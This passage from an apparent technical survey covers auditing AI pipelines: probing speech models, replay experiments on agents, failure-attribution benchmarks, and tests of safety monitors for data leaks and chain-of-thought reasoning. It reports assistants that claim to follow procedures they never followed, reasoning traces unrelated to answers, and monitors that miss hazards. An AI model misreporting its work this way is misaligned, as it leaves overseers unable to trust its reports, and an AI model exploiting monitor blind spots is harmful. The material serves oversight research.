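Speech systems lose information in a similar way. Many transcribe speech before a language model reads it, and the transcript leaves out how the words sounded. Others encode the sound and pass it directly to the language model. Koduru and colleagues traced speaking style through three systems of the second kind, using recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered. They trained linear probes to identify the style on three speakers and tested them on a fourth. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

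| Model | Encoder, best layer | Entry to the language side | Last layer | Model's own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| Chroma | 85% | 57% | 60% | 23% |

In Qwen2-Audio, the speaking style was still readable at the last layer but almost absent from the replies. Qwen2-Audio correctly described 1% of the whispered recordings, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The two models have nearly identical encoders, but Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech. Koduru and colleagues think this difference in training is the main cause of the gap. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including whispering and laughing.

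The last step in the table is partly due to scoring. The probes chose from seven labels, while the models described the tone in their own words, which a keyword list then mapped to categories. Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad recordings as "sleepy", which counted as wrong even though it had evidently detected the slow, quiet speech.

Chroma's drop to 57% at the entry is also an unreliable measure of how much information that stage lost, because the probes' accuracy climbed back to 80% in later layers before falling again. By the data-processing inequality, a layer can't recover information that its input has lost. The probe at the entry must therefore have missed at least some of the style information, perhaps because of the averaging over time or because the information took a path that the researchers didn't record. Probes with a hidden layer did no better at the entry, but across the study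 they were usually slightly worse than linear ones, which suggests that they had too little training data to reveal much.

Speaking style is not itself a hazard, so this study mainly shows that the method works on sound. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests cases where sound determines the safe action. It uses 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In nearly all of them, the words stay the same while the sound changes, and the correct action changes with it. In one, a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. In another, a routine radio check has a faint mayday call beneath it.

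The transcripts omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. A system that read only the transcript carried out the routine request in 58% of the calls that required a protective action. Across 28 systems that received the audio, the figure was 41%. All four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the protective hold that the rules require. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these four systems' average score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. The transcript-based system thus loses safety-relevant information at transcription, while the leading audio systems mostly lose it at the policy stage.

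Most of the recordings behind these figures are synthetic, and for most of the scored ones, only an AI judge had checked that the intended cue was audible. That judge agreed with human listeners on just a third of 61 clips. Some apparent failures may therefore involve cues that a person would also have missed, although listeners picked the intended cue in 78% of the judgements that Mangla collected.

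Adding a written description of the voice recovered much of what transcription had removed. With such descriptions, a language model that read only text chose correctly in 76% of emotional calls where the scenario did not state the relevant rule, compared with 57% for the best unaided audio system. The 76% is an upper limit because the descriptions came from the scenario's own specification. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to real hotline recordings. A speech model adds notes about sobbing, sighing or a trembling voice to the transcript, and a language model then rates the severity of the crisis. Adding "person" and "pallet" to the warehouse robot's log would restore lost information in the same way.

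## Experiments that replace or alter one stage

A probe can show that the encoder's output still separates an occupied aisle from an empty one, but not whether that difference affects the wheels. To find out, an auditor has to change something in the pipeline and see whether the outcome changes. If the robot brakes when one stage is working properly and drives on when it isn't, that stage contributed to the failure.

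### Four kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is to give a stage a correct input. Suppose the warehouse robot drove towards a worker in a dim aisle. The auditor could rerun the policy on the encoder's output for the same scene under bright lamps. If the robot now brakes, the policy works with good input, so an earlier stage lost the information. If it still drives on, the policy is faulty, and the encoder may be too.

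The quality of an agent's input can greatly affect its performance. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes ChainSWE, a test in which a coding agent fixes several bugs in the same software, one after another. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

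To measure how much a stage's errors worsen a system's results over many cases, an auditor can replace that stage with a perfect substitute and leave the others unchanged. This is fairly easy in a simulator, which already has the position of every object. Many driving systems have separate components for perception (finding the other road users), prediction (estimating where they will go) and planning (choosing the car's path). The auditor could feed the true positions to the predictor, then the true future paths to the planner, and count the remaining collisions each time. The second substitute is harder to build because other drivers react to the car, so the paths they took in the original run are correct only while the car behaves as it did then.

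The third method copies part of an internal state from a successful run into a failed one. The auditor takes one run in which the policy brakes for a worker and one in which it doesn't, then overwrites part of the second run's state at some layer with the same part from the first. If the robot then brakes, that part contains a difference between the runs that the later layers act on. Copying the entire state shows very little, because everything after that layer then repeats the successful run, so the auditor looks for the smallest part that still makes the robot brake.

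Replay suits agents because they work in a long series of steps. The auditor restores the agent and its surroundings to their state before a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. The change can be small. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers kept the exact wording of a wrong claim but varied whether it appeared as the model's own reasoning or as a message from a user or a tool. This change alone raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

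A correct substitute can also cause new failures. A policy that has only received a noisy encoder's output may behave oddly when its input is perfect, and the auditor would then blame it for a fault that it never shows in service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such conditions "off-support". For example, if an agent deletes a file by mistake and the auditor removes the mistake from the agent's history without restoring the file, the agent faces a situation that no real run would produce. The auditor can avoid this by restarting from before the mistake or by correcting the history and the environment together.

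One check is to apply the substitute to cases the pipeline already handled correctly. If the results get worse, the substitute is disturbing the later stages. This may be why some chart-reading models did worse on questions about a whole plot after Tartaglini and colleagues gave them the correct coordinates.

### When two repairs are needed

Suppose the robot brakes in 40 of 100 staged encounters. In another 10, the worker is outside the camera's view. In the remaining 50, the aisle is dim and the encoder fails to detect the worker. The policy also never learned to brake in dim aisles, even when the encoder detects the worker. The auditor has a perfect substitute for the encoder and another for the policy.

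| Stages repaired | Encounters in which the robot brakes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Encoder only | 40 |
| Policy only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

An auditor who repairs one stage at a time would see no improvement from either repair, and might look for the fault elsewhere. Starting with the fully repaired robot and putting back one faulty stage at a time leads to the opposite mistake. Each faulty stage causes 50 lost encounters when put back alone, so adding the two results gives 100 when only 50 were lost.

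Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both results by averaging a stage's contribution over every possible order of repair:

| Order of repair | Gain from the encoder | Gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, then policy | 0 | 50 |
| Policy, then encoder | 50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 |

For n stages, let v(S) be the score when the stages in the set S are repaired. The credit of stage i is

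φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of stages in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out stage i. The credits always add up to the total gain, here 50.

However, Shapley values don't show what to repair. Suppose instead that the robot has an emergency brake independent of the policy, and both fail in those 50 encounters. Repairing either one would recover all 50, but the Shapley values are again 25 and 25. In the first case the operator has to pay for both repairs, and in the second the cheaper one is enough. The two cases differ in v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), which is +50 in the first and −50 in the second. An auditor should report this figure for any pair of stages that might interact.

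The other drawback is the number of runs required. Exact Shapley values for the robot's five stages require a score for each of 2⁵ = 32 versions of the pipeline. With 800 encounters per version, that is 25,600 runs, compared with 4,800 for the original pipeline and five single repairs. For an agent that took 50 steps, the number of versions is about 10¹⁵, so the auditor has to sample orders at random. Even 100 orders, with ten continuations for each version along the way, would take 51,000 runs.

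*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses such sampling to divide the blame for an agent's failure among its steps. The method keeps the original actions at some steps, has the agent choose again at the others, and measures how often the run still fails. In a synthetic test where the failure required two steps to go wrong together, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and assigned an irrelevant third step about zero. The correct total for the three steps was 0.91. Testing one step at a time counted the same blame twice, as with the emergency brake.

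Shah also points out that when an agent decides its first step again, it decides every later step again too, so a harmless first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. With too few runs, though, this method will miss a late step with a modest effect and blame an earlier one. Shah has validated both methods only on synthetic cases with known answers.

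### Finding the step where an agent failed

Most research on locating agents' failures uses a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the faulty step. The usual starting point is the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The model must find the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

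Three experts read the records and judged which correction would have worked, but nobody carried out the intervention that the definition describes. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them.

In the 2025 study, the model could often tell which agent had failed, but was barely better than chance at finding the step. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for random guessing. Another method found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All four figures are averages over two groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

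Accuracy has since risen considerably. The table combines the 2025 results with those that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compiled in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*:

| Systems | Random guess | Best fixed rule | Best in 2025 study | Best published by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an algorithm | 19% | 16% (always the first step) | 26% | 52% |
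| Built by hand | 4% | 12% (always the last step) | 9% | 28% |

On the hand-built systems, which have much longer records, the best method of 2025 was less accurate than always naming the last step.

Part of the improvement probably comes from better models. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods, including the three from the 2025 study, on all of Who&When with a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods' accuracy on the exact step was between 30% and 36%.

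Other gains come from changing how the model reads. *SAFARI*, presented at ICML 2026, gives a model tools to read and search parts of a record, along with a short-term memory for its findings, instead of loading the whole record at once. It outperformed the previous best by 20% on Who&When and by 19% on part of TRAIL, another benchmark, although it is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Its precision was still 0.58 when the fault lay five times further into the record than the model could read at once.

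Finding the cause of a failure in a long record remains difficult. LongRCA Bench consists of 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as programming, travel planning and using websites. The best method found the exact step that caused the failure in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the responsible agent in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task.

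In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told models to look for evidence they had not yet examined. They tested this on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong attributions. Over four rounds, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608. GPT-5.5's rose from 0.356 to 0.569, but it did just as well when simply asked to reconsider. On short records, including those in Who&When, there was little left to find, and the extra rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

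These accuracies depend on the quality of the labels. When two people independently annotated the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a method that disagrees with the final label may still have found a valid place to intervene.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and looked for an action after which the goal could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the rest, the agent had stopped too early, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. Always naming the last step was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of such runs. On the failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.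 A benchmark score should therefore be reported with the score of the best fixed rule and the share of failures in which replay confirmed the label.

### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

Another approach skips the labels and tests whether a proposed correction works. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any of several replacements leads to success. This can implicate steps that didn't cause the failure, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by chance. If an agent would recover by chance in 20% of reruns, the probability of at least one success in five reruns is 67%, even if the replacements do nothing.

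In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement. As a placebo to correct for luck, it also continues five times from its own original action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

One experiment tested 13 models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, process product recalls and record damaged stock. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is little evidence of which models are better. On five of the failures, no model succeeded.

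The placebo, which replayed the agent's own action at a random step, led to success 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. In one run, the agent had issued the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one for the placebo. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund. The agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded in three of five attempts when left alone, so this correction scored −60.

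This method finds a step where an intervention works, which may not be the step where the error began. For example, an agent may misread a refund policy at step 10 and still be able to correct the mistake at step 40. Knowing about step 40 may be enough for an operator who wants to prevent harm, but a developer who wants to retrain the agent would rather know about step 10.

### Whether a replay repeats the original run

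All of these results rely on restoring the original conditions, which is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed these differences.

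The saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched the original. The final grade was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would also have missed the problem.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. With the settings declared in the original records, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the 29 initial mismatches were harmless. Printed text about when a login expired caused 25 of them, and at least 24 of those 25 runs ended with the same database changes and test results as the originals. In the other four, the printed output and test results matched but the databases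 contained different data.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on what the auditor wants to learn. The same test result may be enough to find out whether an agent completed its task, but if the agent reads the database at its next step, the database must contain the same data. Hosted language models add further variation because, as Shah notes, their output can change even at settings meant to remove randomness. The auditor should therefore also rerun the agent unchanged, compare those runs with the original, and include any disagreement in the uncertainty of the credit assigned to each stage.

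### Changing one component around an agent

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* demonstrates its software package by varying what agents remember about a user and comparing the sources the agents cite about the 2026 US midterm elections.

The experiment tested every combination of six models, ten memory conditions and five questions ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. Every model received the same ten search results for a given question, and each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one, with the results in the same order. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the memory's content and not just its presence.

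Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It raised the share of answers citing an article with misinformation or a conspiracy theory by an average of 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.0). The effect depended strongly on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Anyone who tested the memory with only an OpenAI model would have found no such effect. The interval doesn't account for the choice of questions, because its calculation uses the same five questions throughout.

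Fixing the search results isolates the effect of memory on which sources a model chooses. In a real product, the memory might also change what the agent searches for, and this design deliberately excludes that effect. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to let the search results vary.

### Rebuilding decisions from records

A physical robot's surroundings are much harder to restore than a database, so investigators often have to rely on records. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* reports a reconstruction rate of 98.1%, counting a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. The researchers chose the failure rates for the 500 simulated decision cycles. For example, the reason was cut short 2% of the time, and the record of what would have changed the decision timed out 2.5% of the time. The result therefore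 mostly reflects those settings, and real hardware may fail more or less often.

The 98.1% also seems too high by the paper's own definition. The paper counts 23 of the 500 records as not fully reconstructable, which leaves 95.4%. The two failure rates above would give a similar figure, 95.6%, if they were independent. The 98.1% may include partial credit, since one scenario of 100 cycles scored 96.6%, and pass-or-fail scoring of 100 cycles can only give a whole-number percentage.

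A complete record can give an auditor a claim to test, though it doesn't prove that the logged reason was the real one. In one example, a robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and its log included a prediction that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An auditor could rerun the scene with the worker at 2.1 metres and see whether the robot slows down or stops.

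## Tests of monitors with known signals

A monitor may miss a hazard because the evidence never reached it, or because it had the evidence and didn't use it. Both failures lower its score in the same way. A tester can separate them by building cases that contain a known amount of evidence and comparing the monitor's score with the best score that evidence allows.

Suppose the warehouse robot's log reads "slowed for obstacle" after every safe run. The tester uses the same entry for hazardous runs, but changes it to "slowed for person" in a randomly chosen share λ of them. The total variation distance between the safe and hazardous logs is then λ, so the highest balanced accuracy a monitor can achieve from the log is ½ + ½λ, or 70% when λ is 0.4. If a monitor scores 60%, 30 of the 40 points it loses are due to information missing from the log, and the other 10 are due to the monitor's failure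 to use information the log contains.

Setting λ to 0 checks the test itself. If a monitor then reliably scores above 50%, it must be using a clue that the tester included by accident.

### Leaks with a known amount of evidence

Xin Xu ran a test of this kind in September 2026, using the artificial data leaks described earlier. The test has 40 domains, each built around a different personal detail. A customer asks an assistant for the detail, the assistant states a value, and the monitor approves or blocks the exchange. Each detail has four equally plausible values. For each case, a program picks two of them and assigns one to this customer and the other to another customer, with equal probability either way. The assistant states the customer's own value in safe cases and the other customer's value in hazardous ones. Because the assignment is random, the text contains no evidence of whether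 a case is safe or hazardous. To add evidence, the program takes the leaked value from the wrong kind of detail in a share λ of the leaks, as with the blood group given as an address.

With no evidence, the nine language models in the study averaged about 51%, in line with the 50% limit. With complete evidence, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for the requested detail. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

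Xin Xu then told the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the detail requested. Among the seven models tested with and without this instruction, the average score with complete evidence rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. With no evidence, the same models stayed at about 49%, as the theory requires. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the lack of a checking procedure. The remaining 16 points are unexplained.

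Monitors today can probably do better than 60.9%. The models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are all far behind current models. The basic prompt asked only whether the session was safe to release, and the models had to answer within 40 tokens, which left almost no room to reason first. The effect of the added instruction is more useful to an operator, because it took only one short addition to the prompt.

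### A second run, imagined and executed

When a single exchange contains no evidence, the monitor needs a second run with the other customer's data changed. Xin Xu gave the models an executed second run in some tests and asked them to imagine one in others. Some models also received a rule telling them to compare the two values and block if they differed. In a third condition, the monitor could see the customer's true record. The average balanced accuracies were:

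| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The extra evidence and the rule worked only in combination. The imagined runs were useless because the models had no information about what a real run would contain. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four values at random. The models repeated the value they had read in 62% of cases, and when they did, they nearly always approved the exchange.

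When Xin Xu let models answer "cannot verify" in cases that nobody could have decided, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the safe exchanges. An operator who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell that either monitor was guessing.

The main result also held for records from server software with a real caching bug, where the average was 51.0% with one exchange and 92.6% with a second run and the rule. It carried over less well to sycophancy, in which an assistant's verdict on a claim depends on the user's stated opinion. The second run and the rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on data leaks and 50% on sycophancy. As records grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. An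 auditor therefore has to test a monitor on the hazard and record length it will handle in use.

### Choosing what to compare

The monitors compared only the requested value across runs, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice and a monitor that blocked every difference would block almost everything. They scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, close to the theoretical limits of 87.5% and 99.2%.

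But a leak may also occur in a passing remark elsewhere in the answer. The narrow rule caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested value but only 1.4% of leaks in remarks. A broad rule that covered any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in remarks, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

Xin Xu derives a formula for this trade-off. Let P be the probability that a leak falls in one of the parts that the monitor compares, and β the probability that none of those parts changes harmlessly between runs. Then

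balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + Pβ)

Suppose one part of the answer accounts for 60% of leaks and never changes harmlessly. A monitor that compares only this part scores 80%. If it also compares a second part, which accounts for the other 40% but changes harmlessly half the time, P rises to 1, β falls to 0.5 and the score drops to 75%, so comparing more of the output can make a monitor worse. It is better to compare meanings instead of exact wording, since meanings change harmlessly much less often.

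### A flawed benchmark that two models approved

Xin Xu wrote the pairs of values in the first version of the benchmark by hand. A simple statistical test showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs whose values had a natural order. A fair coin would give a result that lopsided about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat 50% by blocking large values, without knowing anything about the customer. Two leading language models missed this pattern when they checked all 40 domains, and agreed that nobody could tell a leak from a safe answer.

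Three findings changed once the coin toss replaced the handwritten pairs. One model that had seemed impossible to help reached 79% with help. Reasoning had seemed to make monitors worse, but this result reversed. The average for models that could see the true record but had no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the value. An auditor who needs cases with no evidence should generate them randomly and test them statistically for bias, because a model's approval is weak evidence that they contain no hidden clues.

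### Text records and internal states

A monitor could read a model's internal states instead of its text. If the conversation settles a fact, a single internal state can't contain more information about that fact than the text does, by the data-processing inequality. Internal states are more useful for questions the text leaves open, such as why the model chose its answer.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied tools in which one trained model describes an internal state in English and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description. Developers have mostly judged these tools by how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. Denamganaï proves that this score can't guarantee that a monitor can trust the descriptions. Suppose the first model always wrote "pallet" for "person" and the second always swapped them back. The rebuilt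 states would be as accurate as before, but anyone reading the descriptions would see "pallet" wherever the state represented a person.

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested the descriptions directly on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with just under 100 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote true statements and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A second language model then had to pick the true version using either the transcript or the description. The false versions might give themselves away by their wording, so the test also ran with evidence from the wrong conversation, which set a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

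gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, descriptions of Qwen's states led to a score of 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%.

| What the monitor read | Gain |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 92–100% |
| Description of a Gemma state | 25–26% |
| Description of a Qwen state | 12% |
| Answer from a model trained to answer questions about states (Gemma only) | 19% |
| List of words the state most favours | at most 7% |

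The descriptions showed which conversation a state came from, but usually left out or garbled the details that separated true statements from false ones.

The comparison somewhat favors the transcript monitor. Each description covered a single internal state from one point near the end of the conversation, while the monitor read everything up to that point. A model reading the transcript had also screened the false statements, which partly explains the near-perfect transcript score. The results are therefore better evidence about descriptions of single states than about internal states in general.

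In a second experiment, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to one option, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. The transcript didn't settle this, because either way it showed a hint naming a letter and then the model choosing that letter. Only a run without the hint, which no monitor saw, revealed whether the model would have chosen it anyway. A linear probe found the difference in the model's internal state, but the tool's English descriptions of that state never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them had gains of at most 8%. The information was therefore lost when the tool turned the state into English.

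That result also needed a check for accidental clues, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. A monitor that knew the right answers could therefore do well without any evidence about the model. This shortcut alone gave a gain of 57%, so Denamganaï also scored the monitors on questions where every hint was wrong.

In an audit, the tool that describes internal states is another stage that loses information. If the auditor already knows which hazard to look for, a probe is probably a better way to read those states. Descriptions may still help suggest what to look for.

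### The Compliance Gap

An AI agent's written account may also leave out what it did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied assistants that had to follow a set procedure, such as opening each of 50 files individually. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the assistant claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which it does. In 60 sessions with a plain request, six models claimed to comply at least 90% of the time, but their tool-use records showed that they never did. When explicitly told not to read files in batches, four of the six complied at least 90% of the time. Compliance also varied by task, averaging 97% when models had to record a reason for each decision and 4% when they had to mask personal data before analysing it.

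Shin argues that no person or program can reliably detect the gap from the text alone. Let B be 1 if the assistant followed the procedure and 0 if not, and let Y be its text. The part of the behaviour that the text does not predict is

D = B − E[B|Y]

where E[B|Y] is the probability of compliance given the text. The theorem states that the text contains no information about D, but the proof assumes that D is independent of the text, as an appendix acknowledges.

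For a yes-or-no behaviour, this assumption holds only if the text reveals either everything about compliance or nothing. Suppose half of an assistant's reports are detailed and half are brief, and it followed the procedure in 80% of the sessions with detailed reports and 20% of the others. D is then 0.2 or −0.8 after a detailed report and 0.8 or −0.2 after a brief one, so it depends on the text and the assumption fails. In this example, a monitor that approved only the detailed reports would have a balanced accuracy of 80%. The proof therefore can't show that text is uninformative, because it assumes so from the start, except in the case where the text reveals everything.

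Shin's measurements suggest that text contains a little information. Nine people sorted 29 sessions into three classes from the text alone. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had complied. But raters who distrusted every report would also recognise none of them, even if the text were informative, and balanced accuracy can't be calculated without the raters' accuracy on the other sessions. Six language models did better on the same sessions. They averaged between 40% and 53%, and the best reached 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. These results are preliminary and the sample is small.

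Xin Xu's bound is the safer way to make Shin's point. A text-only monitor is limited by how much the reports from compliant and non-compliant sessions differ. That difference may be very small when an assistant writes "I read each file" in both. The solution is to give the monitor the record of tool calls. Shin reports that automatic scoring of this record was at least 95% accurate.

Fixed rules work well on such records. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that applies explicit rules to an agent's actions, such as requiring consent before certain steps. The monitor caught every violation of its rules, which is guaranteed if it extracts the relevant facts correctly, and raised no false alarms in 200 ordinary dialogues. Given the sample size, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The monitor also cannot detect harmful actions that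 no rule covers.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test for how much this reasoning reveals. In an intervention test, something is added to the input, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor identifies which steps the model used, for example which theorems it applied. In an outcome test, the monitor predicts a property of the final answer without seeing it. The score for outcome tests is the geometric mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so a monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero. A monitor that is right on 90% of one kind of case and 40% of the other scores 60%, slightly below its balanced accuracy of 65%.

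*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises work by Guan and colleagues, which found that most leading models are fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor on tests of this kind.

Intervention tests are less exact than Xin Xu's because the tester often doesn't know whether the hint changed the model's answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the model might have given the same answer without it. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 60 questions but would have picked it anyway in 25 of them. A monitor that correctly reports the hint's influence in only the other 35 would be wrongly marked down for 25 misses. Also running each question without the hint, as Denamganaï did, largely avoids this problem.

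A monitor may judge badly even when it has all the relevant material. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a correct reference answer. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, its accuracy was 42%, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. With so few analyses, this is weak evidence that the jury was worse than this baseline, but it was not much better.

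The jury mostly erred in the dangerous direction, by accepting incorrect analyses. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 such analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that two human experts rejected because the functions involved do not behave as described. When a stricter marking scheme required quoted evidence from the code, the jury rejected almost everything. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. The material therefore seems to contain evidence that the jury failed to use.

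Li, Ma and colleagues also had a monitor judge whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor judged a small set of cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. A good score alone doesn't show that the written reasoning helped, so testers should also run the monitor without the reasoning.

Some written reasoning may have little to do with the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models solving school maths problems often reached the right answer through invalid steps, especially on harder problems, although the set-up didn't reward misleading anyone. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested which steps mattered by cutting the reasoning off at different points. The answer stayed right or improved more often after a cut at a step classed as confabulated than after a cut at a comparable ordinary step. Many such steps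 probably come after the model has settled on its answer. In the same study, however, the model's answer did shift partway through on some harder tasks, so monitors can't simply ignore the later steps.

### Summaries, shorter reasoning and shorter logs

A monitor often gets a shortened version of the record. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only a summary of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the displayed summary. The difference in length doesn't show what information a monitor loses. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that summaries may remove signs of doubt and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but their experiments don't measure this.

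Training a model to reason more briefly can also remove evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) measured how much further training could restore while keeping the reasoning short:

| Questions | Saving in length kept | Lost monitorability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 80% | 56% |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 87% | 40% |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 35% | 79% |
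| Competition maths (AIME) | 21% | 54% |

Each row shows one training setting. On the exam questions, the settings that recovered more of the evidence lost most of the saving. Results were worst on maths, where no setting recovered more than 54% of the average loss.

Shortening an agent's record may remove information that a monitor needs, even if the agent doesn't. *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression* (2026) describes a tool that shortens the terminal output a coding agent reads. The researchers inspected eight events flagged as possibly critical losses. Only one affected the agent, which noticed that part of a file was missing and asked for the full version. In five of the others, the missing text was confirmation lines from software installations. The agent didn't need those lines, but a monitor checking what it had installed might.

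Failures are much easier to diagnose with complete logs than with partial ones. In the simulated failures of *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), diagnosis succeeded 79% of the time with complete logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs, and never without logs. The exact figures depend on how the researchers built the simulation.

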